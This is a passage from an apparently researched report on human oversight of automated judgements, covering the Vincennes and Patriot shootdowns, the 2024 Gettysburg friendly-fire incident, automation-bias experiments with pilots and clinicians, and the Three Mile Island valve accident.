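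According to the report, the coordinator's behaviour also had a social cause. He thought the officer in the anti-air coordinator's seat was weak, so he took over some of the leadership. He repeated his reports in every gap on the command circuit, in case the gun battle distracted people from the aircraft, and by the end he was shouting.

Fogarty suggested that all this "may have" played a major role, but he also offered simpler possibilities. The coordinator may have swapped the figures for range and altitude, or called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. "Twelve, eleven, ten" would then have sounded like an aircraft losing height. The crew's memories of the altitude are unreliable. Several operators remembered about 7,800 feet around the time of firing, but according to the tapes, the aircraft passed that height about 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards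 the sea.

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, the Navy had warned of attacks over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a battle in April. Of the 150 aircraft that US ships in the region had challenged in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But these were aircraft that had already caused concern. Departures from the airport suggested that an airliner was more likely, since ten civil flights were scheduled that Sunday, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days.

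Rogers also gave weight to the aircraft's silence. The *Vincennes* had warned it repeatedly on the military and international distress frequencies. But the Navy's briefing for ships entering the Gulf had said that neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on the military frequency, so silence there didn't indicate which kind of aircraft it was. Some warnings on that frequency were also addressed to an "Iranian F-14", and an airline pilot would have been unlikely to think they were meant for him. The airliner should have been listening on the international frequency, though Fogarty thought its pilots were probably too busy during the climb.

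### The *Sides* and the *Stark*

The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft with its own radar. Its operators saw it climbing and transmitting a Mode III code, and two of them identified it as a regular Iranian passenger flight. They recalled telling the officer in charge, who didn't remember hearing it. In the last minute, people in the control room were yelling about a commercial aircraft. The timeline shows no message to the *Vincennes* about any of this, although Rogers had taken tactical command of the *Sides* about three minutes earlier.

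The captain of the *Sides* had already judged the aircraft to be no threat. He gave four reasons: its course would take it clear of his ship, it emitted no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights of this kind had been harmless. The third reason meant that he could dismiss the threat without deciding whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner. The first did not apply to the *Vincennes*, which lay in the aircraft's path. The *Sides* therefore had good independent evidence about the aircraft's identity, but its captain's judgement rested partly on whether the aircraft was a threat to his ship, which was easier to decide than what the aircraft was.

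Rogers also had a recent example of the opposite error, a ship failing to defend itself. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the US frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement and told commanders they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Fogarty listed the *Stark* attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision.

Such a precedent can lower the probability of attack at which a captain should fire. If he considers it *k* times as bad to spare a real attacker as to shoot down an airliner, he should fire once that probability exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If the attack on the *Stark* led him to treat the loss of his ship as four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and one false cue can be enough to push his estimate above it.

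Crowe thought the false cues did not change the outcome. Without the F-14 report, he reasoned, the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile" contact, closing fast from a military airfield in the middle of a battle, and he doubted that its altitude alone would have been decisive. Crist, however, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been decisive.

Rogers's conduct supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He was evidently still weighing the information, so a report that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet might have made him wait longer. He could not have waited much longer, though, because his missiles became less effective inside 10 miles.

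The false picture persisted after the shootdown. The *Vincennes* reported that it had shot down an F-14, and Crowe then told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how Fogarty's report contradicted Crowe on all three points.

### Rival explanations

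Five psychologists told Congress in October 1988 that predictable failures of judgement under stress, made worse by complex technology, had contributed to the accident. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) notes that they relied on the Fogarty report and its endorsements, while a Navy medical team that had spent three days with the crew was more doubtful. According to the team's report, as later quoted by Rogers, it was "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, had all distorted the data in the same way.

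That argument is weaker because the five people may not have misread their screens independently. Many of them shared a voice circuit, and Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the others had reached their conclusion on their own. One man's loud, repeated reports could explain what the rest believed they had seen.

Rogers preferred a technical explanation, which Dotterway developed in a master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). Aegis gives each aircraft a track number. It first gave Flight 655 the number 4474, then changed it to 4131 about a minute later because the *Sides* was using 4131 for the same aircraft. At 06:51 a report from the British ship *Manchester* on the shared data link used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who entered the old number after that would have seen another aircraft's data. Dotterway statistically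 compared the crew's recollections with the tapes and concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart. According to Roberts, the second was a descending US Navy A-6.

Parts of the official timeline fit this account. One operator called up track 4474, which was moving at 448 knots, for five seconds. Two other crew members remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, though the tapes recorded about 380. Fogarty rejected a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but an operator could still have called up the old number. But a five-second look at one console does not explain the coordinator's repeated reports of a descent. The thesis also drew on interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in the result. A mix-up could explain some of the wrong speeds, but nobody has shown that it caused the reports of a descent.

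Dotterway also makes an organisational argument that does not depend on the second aircraft. She argues that the team lacked negative feedback, a signal that corrects a system when it drifts off course, and that stress mattered less than the Navy had held. The evidence on the ship's displays and communications supports her. The command circuit was meant for a few coordinators, but many others had joined it, overloading it so much that the crew had to switch between two channels. The adviser was supposed to assess the air threat and act as the ship's radio link to the regional command. Fogarty concluded that this double role made it harder for the adviser to judge the aircraft independently.

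John Barry and Roger Charles wrote in *Newsweek* in 1992 that the Navy had covered up a fiasco caused by an overeager captain and a panicked crew. Fogarty's findings confirm that the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters while fighting the gunboats. If Captain Rogers had not pressed that fight, he would have had more attention for the aircraft. The fight explains why the crew were rushed, but not why they reported that the aircraft was descending.

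The organisational explanation is the most useful one for designing oversight, because it holds whichever account of the altitude error is true. The coordinator may have distorted the numbers, swapped two figures or looked at the wrong aircraft. In each case, someone needed to compare his report with the readout before the captain acted, but nobody had this as a protected task.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

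In the Iraq war of 2003, crews made the opposite error by accepting a wrong picture from an automated system. Patriot is a US Army system that detects, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles, with an automatic mode for responding to fast attacks. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query, probably because its IFF equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

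The Patriot crew had little information to check the system's classification of the Tornado against. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that other units shared. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats rather than false alarms.

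The crew's oversight was only output approval. They confirmed that the object the system had identified as an incoming missile met the conditions for firing, but they had neither the training nor the data to question whether it was a missile.

On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers readied while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without a separate order to shoot. If that is right, no human specifically approved the shot, although people had been involved at every step.

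In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but that in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even if the software had misclassified an aircraft as a missile only once in a million observations, crews would have faced several false threats. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it.

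John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the losses for the Army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He did not think putting a person back in control would be enough. In his view, the Army had automated the work without considering what was left for people to do, and then trained them with rote drills that did not prepare them to judge an ambiguous track. He also criticised the Army for often giving junior people crucial seats at the consoles and moving soldiers on before they had become experts.

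Hawley had worked on Patriot since its early years, and his diagnosis fits the British inquiry's findings on training. But nobody has compared how experienced and inexperienced crews handle the same false tracks under wartime conditions. Better training also would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder or delivered the missing radios sooner, so it is hard to say how many of these deaths it would have prevented.

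### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier's strike group. The *Gettysburg* had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The jet's pilot thought the ship's missile was meant for a drone or a cruise missile until it changed course towards his aircraft.

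Nobody was killed or seriously injured, but the ship also came close to shooting down a second F/A-18. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders realised what was happening too late for it to help. The Navy's investigation found a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

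According to the Navy's summary, quoted by Janes, the causes included too little joint training between the cruiser and the strike group, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

The *Vincennes* had some of the same weaknesses. It left a fleet exercise early to deploy and missed two more exercises designed for the Gulf, although Fogarty considered the crew adequately trained. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" gave a warning, but not a forceful one, and the captain acknowledged it with a raised hand. That would have been much harder to do if the officer had told him that the aircraft was climbing and asked the adviser to read out its altitude.

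### Did the services learn?

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crist ordered a correction to the directive that classified every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a range gate that would follow the selected aircraft, and exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy later paid for research on decision aids and team training.

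Crist had also issued one administrative censure. According to papers the U.S. Department of Defense released with the report, Crowe advised against it, partly because the publicity would turn a private lesson into a punishment, and the Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw it.

The U.S. Army revised Patriot training after 2003 and added an advanced course for selected officers, but Hawley still saw a shortage of expertise in 2017. After the *Gettysburg* incident, the Navy said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions" and stressed that it needed to keep investing in its people.

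The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich credits the Navy with a more thorough change. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) he reports, relying on Scharre, that Aegis ships adopted the practices of *high-reliability organisations*, which do hazardous work with very few serious accidents. People in these organisations look for small signs of failure, distrust simple explanations and let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide, whatever their rank. Researchers developed the concept partly by studying flight operations on aircraft carriers. Dietterich argues that any AI system used for dangerous work needs such an organisation around it.

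Scharre visited an Aegis training centre and talked to experienced officers. He described crews who decide in advance what the system may do automatically, test those settings and keep close control over firing. He found this very different from the trust Patriot crews had placed in their system. His account is credible as a description of how the Navy wants Aegis crews to work.

It is weaker evidence of how they work at sea. Forceful backup is a good example of a high-reliability practice that lets knowledge override rank, and the Navy found too little of it on the *Gettysburg*. Formal standards are not a reliable guide either. The *Vincennes* held the Navy's highest ratings for training and readiness in April 1988, less than three months before it shot down the airliner.

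Aegis crews in the Red Sea also shot down many real drones and missiles, so one bad night does not show that the whole fleet has failed to change. A proper test would compare how often crews misidentified aircraft before and after the reforms, including cases in which someone caught the mistake before the ship fired. Without those figures, the evidence shows at most that some Aegis crews work this way. The crew of the *Gettysburg* did not, although they had the same system and official doctrine.

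In all four shootings, there was evidence against the picture somewhere, but the people who fired clearly had it on their own consoles in only one.

| Case | Who held the wrong picture | Contrary evidence | Who could have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | The *Vincennes* command team, who believed that an F-14 was attacking, while the Aegis data were right | Steady climb, Mode III replies, a Mode II signal nobody could reproduce, the view from the *Sides* | The information coordinator, the captain's adviser, the captain, officers on the *Sides* |
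| British Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot's software, then the crew who accepted its classification | The wider air picture, and the jet's changing flight path if the crew had waited | The battery crew, with working communications and more time; headquarters, with a better link to the battery |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Patriot's software, then the soldiers who acted on the false missile track | The planned flights of friendly aircraft, and any radar that did not show a missile | The battery and its headquarters, before they made the launchers ready |
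| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | The *Gettysburg* crew, who believed that a cruise missile was approaching | The carrier's knowledge of which of its own aircraft were flying | The cruiser's watch team, through forceful backup; the strike group's commanders, through an earlier warning |

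## What do experiments show about people who start from a machine's assessment?

The Patriot crews started from a label the software had given the track. We can't tell from their cases how much the label changed their thinking, because nobody asked a comparable crew to judge the same track without it. In experiments, researchers can make that comparison by giving similar people the same case with and without a machine's assessment. They can also make the assessment wrong on purpose. In both kinds of experiment, they record what people look at and decide.

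Researchers divide automation bias into *errors of commission* (following a system's wrong advice) and *errors of omission* (missing what the system did not report). A re-assessor who sees a wrong message on a screen can question it, but has no message to question when the system fails to report something.

### Planning a route around a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown 9,300 hours on average as commercial pilots. They thought aloud while they worked through four cases. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program:

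- **No proposals.** The pilot drew routes on a map, and the program worked out fuel, arrival time and altitude.
- **Proposals on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic proposal.** The program suggested a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one. The pilot could still ask for others or draw his own.

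All three groups had the same weather data. The program's one weakness was that it calculated routes as if the forecast were certain. A pilot who wanted to test its picture of the situation had to ask what would happen if the storm moved somewhere else.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route, and all 30 pilots went north of it. In each group that received computer proposals, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which turned south close to the forecast edge of the storm. Of the pilots without proposals, two chose that route and six kept farther from the storm.

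Layton and colleagues traced the difference to one step. A pilot who drew his own route had to choose each leg, so he zoomed in on the point where the route could turn south and saw how near the storm was. Several then talked about what the storm might do. Of the 20 pilots who could get proposals from the computer, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it was fine. The groups mostly opened the same kinds of weather data, but these 18 looked less closely and stopped sooner.

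The computer's proposals helped in the second case. The smaller storm cell was to the south, which made a southern route look attractive, but that side had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots without proposals went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. Nearly everyone who could get proposals went north.

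Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the automatic proposal would be a poor route, between two severe storm cells that might grow together. A western route was better. One pilot without proposals chose the poor route, compared with three who could ask for proposals and four who received one automatically.

The four were not simply obeying the computer. The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten worked out detailed routes in more than one direction.

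| Case | No proposals | Proposals on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Line of storms across the route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Headwinds to the south | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Poor automatic proposal | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Single storm near Dallas | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In the third case, the pilots who got an automatic proposal from the computer compared the most alternatives and still did worst. Several of them worked out the western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They saw no other option, so they went back to the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. They had examined the western route more critically than the computer's. One of these pilots said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

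The fourth case produced no clear difference in the routes pilots chose. There were few plausible ways round the storm, and the choice depended mainly on whether a pilot cared more about saving fuel or about extra distance from the weather.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, stressed that one design had led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. But the difference was between four pilots and one, in groups of ten. If the design had made no difference, chance would split five such pilots at least that unevenly about 30 percent of the time. The statistical evidence from the first case is much stronger, but the computer's route in that case was acceptable. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that a proposal changes how people evaluate a plan, but provides only weak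 evidence that it leads them to accept bad ones.

Layton and colleagues called overreliance and excessive trust "rather shallow labels" for these results. Their account of what made pilots zoom in is more useful to a designer, but they worked it out after the sessions. They had expected automatic proposals to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that the first case would show this effect. As designers, they had overlooked the uncertain forecast themselves.

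Pilots also made errors without the proposals. One arrived at the poor eastern route in the third case by choosing one waypoint at a time without comparing whole routes. Another went all the way around the storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

Smith's group then ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, and described it in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. The 1997 paper by Smith and colleagues, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, covers both groups of participants and concludes that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation can influence how they assess the situation, as well as which solution they prefer.

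### When the system reports nothing

The pilots in these experiments always knew that there was a storm. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on what happens when people also depend on a system to tell them that something is wrong. They had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft and monitor its gauges, which were always correct and which everyone could read. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right but missed a few events and gave a few wrong instructions.

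When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulated cockpit. The pilots missed about half of the automation failures that occurred without a warning. They also received a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine instruments looked normal. Every pilot who dealt with the message shut the engine down, although they had said that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Afterwards, two-thirds remembered at least one other sign of a fire, though there had been none.

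Shutting down a healthy engine may be a sensible precaution if a real fire could destroy the aircraft and it can fly on the other engine. The decision alone is therefore weak evidence that the pilots misjudged the situation. The false memories are stronger evidence, because caution does not explain why someone would remember a reading that never appeared. They also mean that an operator's later account of what evidence she checked is unreliable.

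Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in a 2010 review that limited attention explains much of this. In this research, *complacency* means checking an automated process less often than it needs, usually because other tasks compete for attention. A person who has seen a system work well looks at its raw data less often and spends the time on other tasks. She then misses failures that the system does not report and follows wrong advice because she has not checked it. She may even look at a reading that contradicts the advice without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible, and that simple practice does not solve the problem.

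In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures.

The engineer and psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. If a gauge goes wrong once a year, someone with five other gauges to watch should look at it rarely, and will therefore sometimes miss a failure. To show that she was complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often. Deciding in hindsight that a crew was fixated raises the same difficulty. Still, the comparison with people who had no aid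 shows that the students with the aid missed events they could have caught without it, whatever the best checking rate was.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) applies the attention account to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and adds that the models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

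### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments are in medicine. A common model for them is a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in clinical reasoning, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the researchers simulated the AI and chose how often it was wrong.

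*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a working system that uses an LLM to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then gives an answer with citations. In the test, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. All but three of the physicians had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after it. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own.

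Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they treated CORA's advice was closely related to what they thought of its citations.

| Situation | Physician judged a citation supportive | Physician judged none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
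| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A citation that seemed to support a wrong answer was therefore dangerous, although the figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The study also does not show that the citations caused people to change their minds. Each physician judged the sources and decided on the answer within minutes, so those whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues tried to limit this with an instruction above every rating to judge the sources separately from whether the answer was correct. Researchers could test whether citations change minds by randomly attaching strong or weak ones to the same wrong answer.

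The physicians used the citations to check the answer, as a careful reviewer should. But the same system had chosen both the answer and the citations, so the citations were not independent evidence. A real guideline can appear to support a wrong diagnosis if the system retrieves the passage for the wrong disease.

People do not always reject advice they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5 percent of cases correctly when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident when the system was on,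 and this added confidence was unrelated to whether the system was right.

### Does experience protect people?

Experience protects people from being misled by a machine in some studies, but barely at all in others. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* studied medical students and primary-care doctors who diagnosed ear infections with advice from an invented AI. The study used a ratio in which values above 1 mean that the AI misled people towards wrong diagnoses. The ratio was 1.4 for the students and fell steadily with experience, to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of practice. The most experienced doctors were not just ignoring the AI, since they were also less likely than the students to keep their own wrong answers when it was right.

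*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar difference among people reading X-rays. Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, both overall and among students. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

But very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still lost more than 36 percentage points, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and their flying experience. The airline pilots with the false engine fire were professionals too. Experience probably helps most when a person can form her own view from the image in front of her, as a doctor who has seen thousands of eardrums does before the AI offers one. Layton's pilots knew a great deal about storms, but that did not help them if they never looked at the place where the forecast mattered.

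### When people catch the errors

Some recent studies found few harmful changes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without AI in a randomised trial. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

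In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the other side of a 25 percent threshold on the AI's advice only 67 times. In 38 of these switches they abandoned a correct judgement, and in 29 they corrected a wrong one. Under time pressure, they abandoned correct judgements about as often, in roughly 7 percent of assessments, but the resulting errors seemed larger. Too little data remained after filtering for the planned statistical tests, so these results are only descriptive.

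That 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it is a poor measure of how persuasive the wrong advice was and cannot be compared directly with Dratsch's figures. How often the advice is wrong also matters. Suppose one system is wrong in 2 percent of cases and its users follow 60 percent of its errors, while another is wrong in 30 percent of cases and its users follow 10 percent of its errors. The first misleads people in 1.2 percent of cases and the second in 3 percent, although the first system's users are much worse at catching mistakes.

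The lung study seems to conflict with the finding that people miss more failures when automation is steadily reliable. The difference may be due to the tasks. Studying each sample closely was already part of the pathologist's job, and the AI did not replace it. Parasuraman's participants had to fly and manage fuel while the automation monitored the engines.

People also reject good advice. The physicians using CORA kept their own wrong answers in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA was right. The pilot study of nurses describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but relied little on either. Overseers who have learned to distrust a system in general will catch its errors but lose most of its benefit.

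### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone. But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever performed better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content looked more promising. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better on their own, and to make the results worse when the AI was.

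The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, but later medical trials follow the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises three of them. In one, access to the LLM GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the trial did not show that doctors using AI did better than the AI alone. A trial that fails to show an advantage does not rule one out, especially if the trial is small.

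The counts that Chanda and colleagues report let us calculate where the benefit was lost. Each row below covers the same 736 decisions.

| Way of answering | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA's answer every time | 644 | 87.5% |
| The right answer whenever either had it | 692 | 94.0% |

The physicians would have scored higher by copying CORA every time. But copying would also have replaced their correct first answers with wrong ones in 48 cases. To do better than CORA, they needed to know when to trust it. They missed 61 correct answers by rejecting CORA's correct advice and lost 17 by abandoning a correct answer when CORA was wrong. In another six cases, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one even though CORA was right.

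These numbers count all errors equally, but a hospital might not. If a wrong switch leads to a dangerous treatment and a rejected suggestion only delays a harmless one, the 17 could matter more than the 61. The balance will also change as models improve. CORA used the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout in this study, but with GPT-5 it answered 93.0 percent of a larger set of similar questions correctly. A person checking such a system has fewer errors to find, and she adds an error each time she overrules a correct answer.

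### Accepting an answer or revising a picture

Most of these experiments test output approval. For example, a radiologist sees an image and a suggested rating, then decides which rating to give. She may change her mind, but no later event shows that the first assessment was wrong, and she does not have to work out which part of the system's picture of the situation caused the error. Other studies come closer to testing re-assessment.

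| Study | Evidence people could use | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | Weather data and their own trial routes | Whether people question the assumption behind a plan |
| Mosier, Skitka and colleagues | Other cockpit instruments | Whether people question a diagnosis or notice an unreported failure |
| Dratsch and colleagues | The same mammogram | Whether people accept a rating |
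| Chanda and colleagues | Sources that the system chose | Whether people accept an answer after giving their own |
| *Doctors vs. Algorithms* | Results from successive patients | Whether people learn that the AI's suggestions are wrong |

In the route-planning experiment, pilots could search for data and question the forecast, but the weather did not change as they worked. At Halden, the plant changed for 40 minutes, but the nuclear crews had formed the wrong picture themselves. None of the studies in the table gave people a machine's wrong picture and then let contrary evidence build up while they acted on it, as happened to the pipeline operator.

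The closest experiment is *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in which physicians saw an AI's classifications of patients, chose whether to give a treatment and then saw what happened to each patient. They struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI, even after seeing them repeatedly. They had no medical history or other tests to consult, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so they may reasonably have assumed that it had. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings led people to adopt less of an AI's bias in an invented diagnostic task. Some of the physicians' difficulty may therefore have come from their beliefs about the AI before they saw the first patient.

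## Did a second assessor on every shift help nuclear plants?

Unlike the pilots and physicians in these experiments, the operators at Three Mile Island had to run a plant while evidence against their picture of the situation built up for more than two hours. After the accident, US regulators made every nuclear plant add an engineer to each shift, the *shift technical advisor* (STA), partly to question what the operators believed about the plant. STAs have worked in control rooms for decades, so there is some evidence about how well the idea works outside the laboratory.

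### The open valve at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure of its cooling water rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and the pressure fell. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it until 6:22.

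The crew believed that the valve had closed and that the reactor had, if anything, too much water. They could interpret each of the main indications in a way that fit that belief.

| What the crew could see | How they understood it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light went out | The valve had closed | The light showed only that the valve was no longer receiving power to open |
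| The water level in the pressurizer rose while pressure fell | The system was filling up with water | Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer |
| The pipe behind the relief valve was hot | The valve had leaked slightly for weeks and had just opened briefly | Cooling water was pouring through the pipe |
| The main coolant pumps shook | The pumps might break, so the crew switched them off | The pumps were moving a mixture of steam and water |

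The second reading did the most harm. Operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would lose control of the pressure. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. Within five minutes of the start of the accident, the crew had cut this to less than 100, which would have been sensible if the system had been full. After they switched off the last of the main pumps at 5:41, the water sank below the top of the core.

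Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut the emergency flow for the same reason. Their reactor was at low power, and they worked out the cause in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning had reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

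### Who closed the block valve?

A second valve, called a block valve, could shut off the line to the relief valve. Two inquiries investigated how the crew came to close it. The mathematician John Kemeny led a commission that reported to President Carter in October 1979, and the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led one that reported to the NRC three months later.

The Rogovin report credits Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who had just arrived to relieve the night crew, with having the block valve closed after he looked at the temperatures behind the relief valve and suspected a leak. The Kemeny report is less certain. It cites testimony from Edward Frederick, one of the operators, that an arriving supervisor had suggested closing the valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

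George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, had brought a fresh viewpoint to the control room before Mehler, arriving at about 4:45. He recalled that he had never seen the pressurizer so full while the pressure was so low. He had noticed the right mismatch, but he had no other account of the situation that would explain it, and the valve stayed open for another hour and a half. Kunder was probably closer than Mehler to the kind of person the regulators later put on every shift.

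Mehler could also test his suspicion by closing the block valve behind the relief valve. This would do no harm if the relief valve was already shut, and the pressure would recover if it was open. He could act without first convincing anyone that their whole picture of the situation was wrong.

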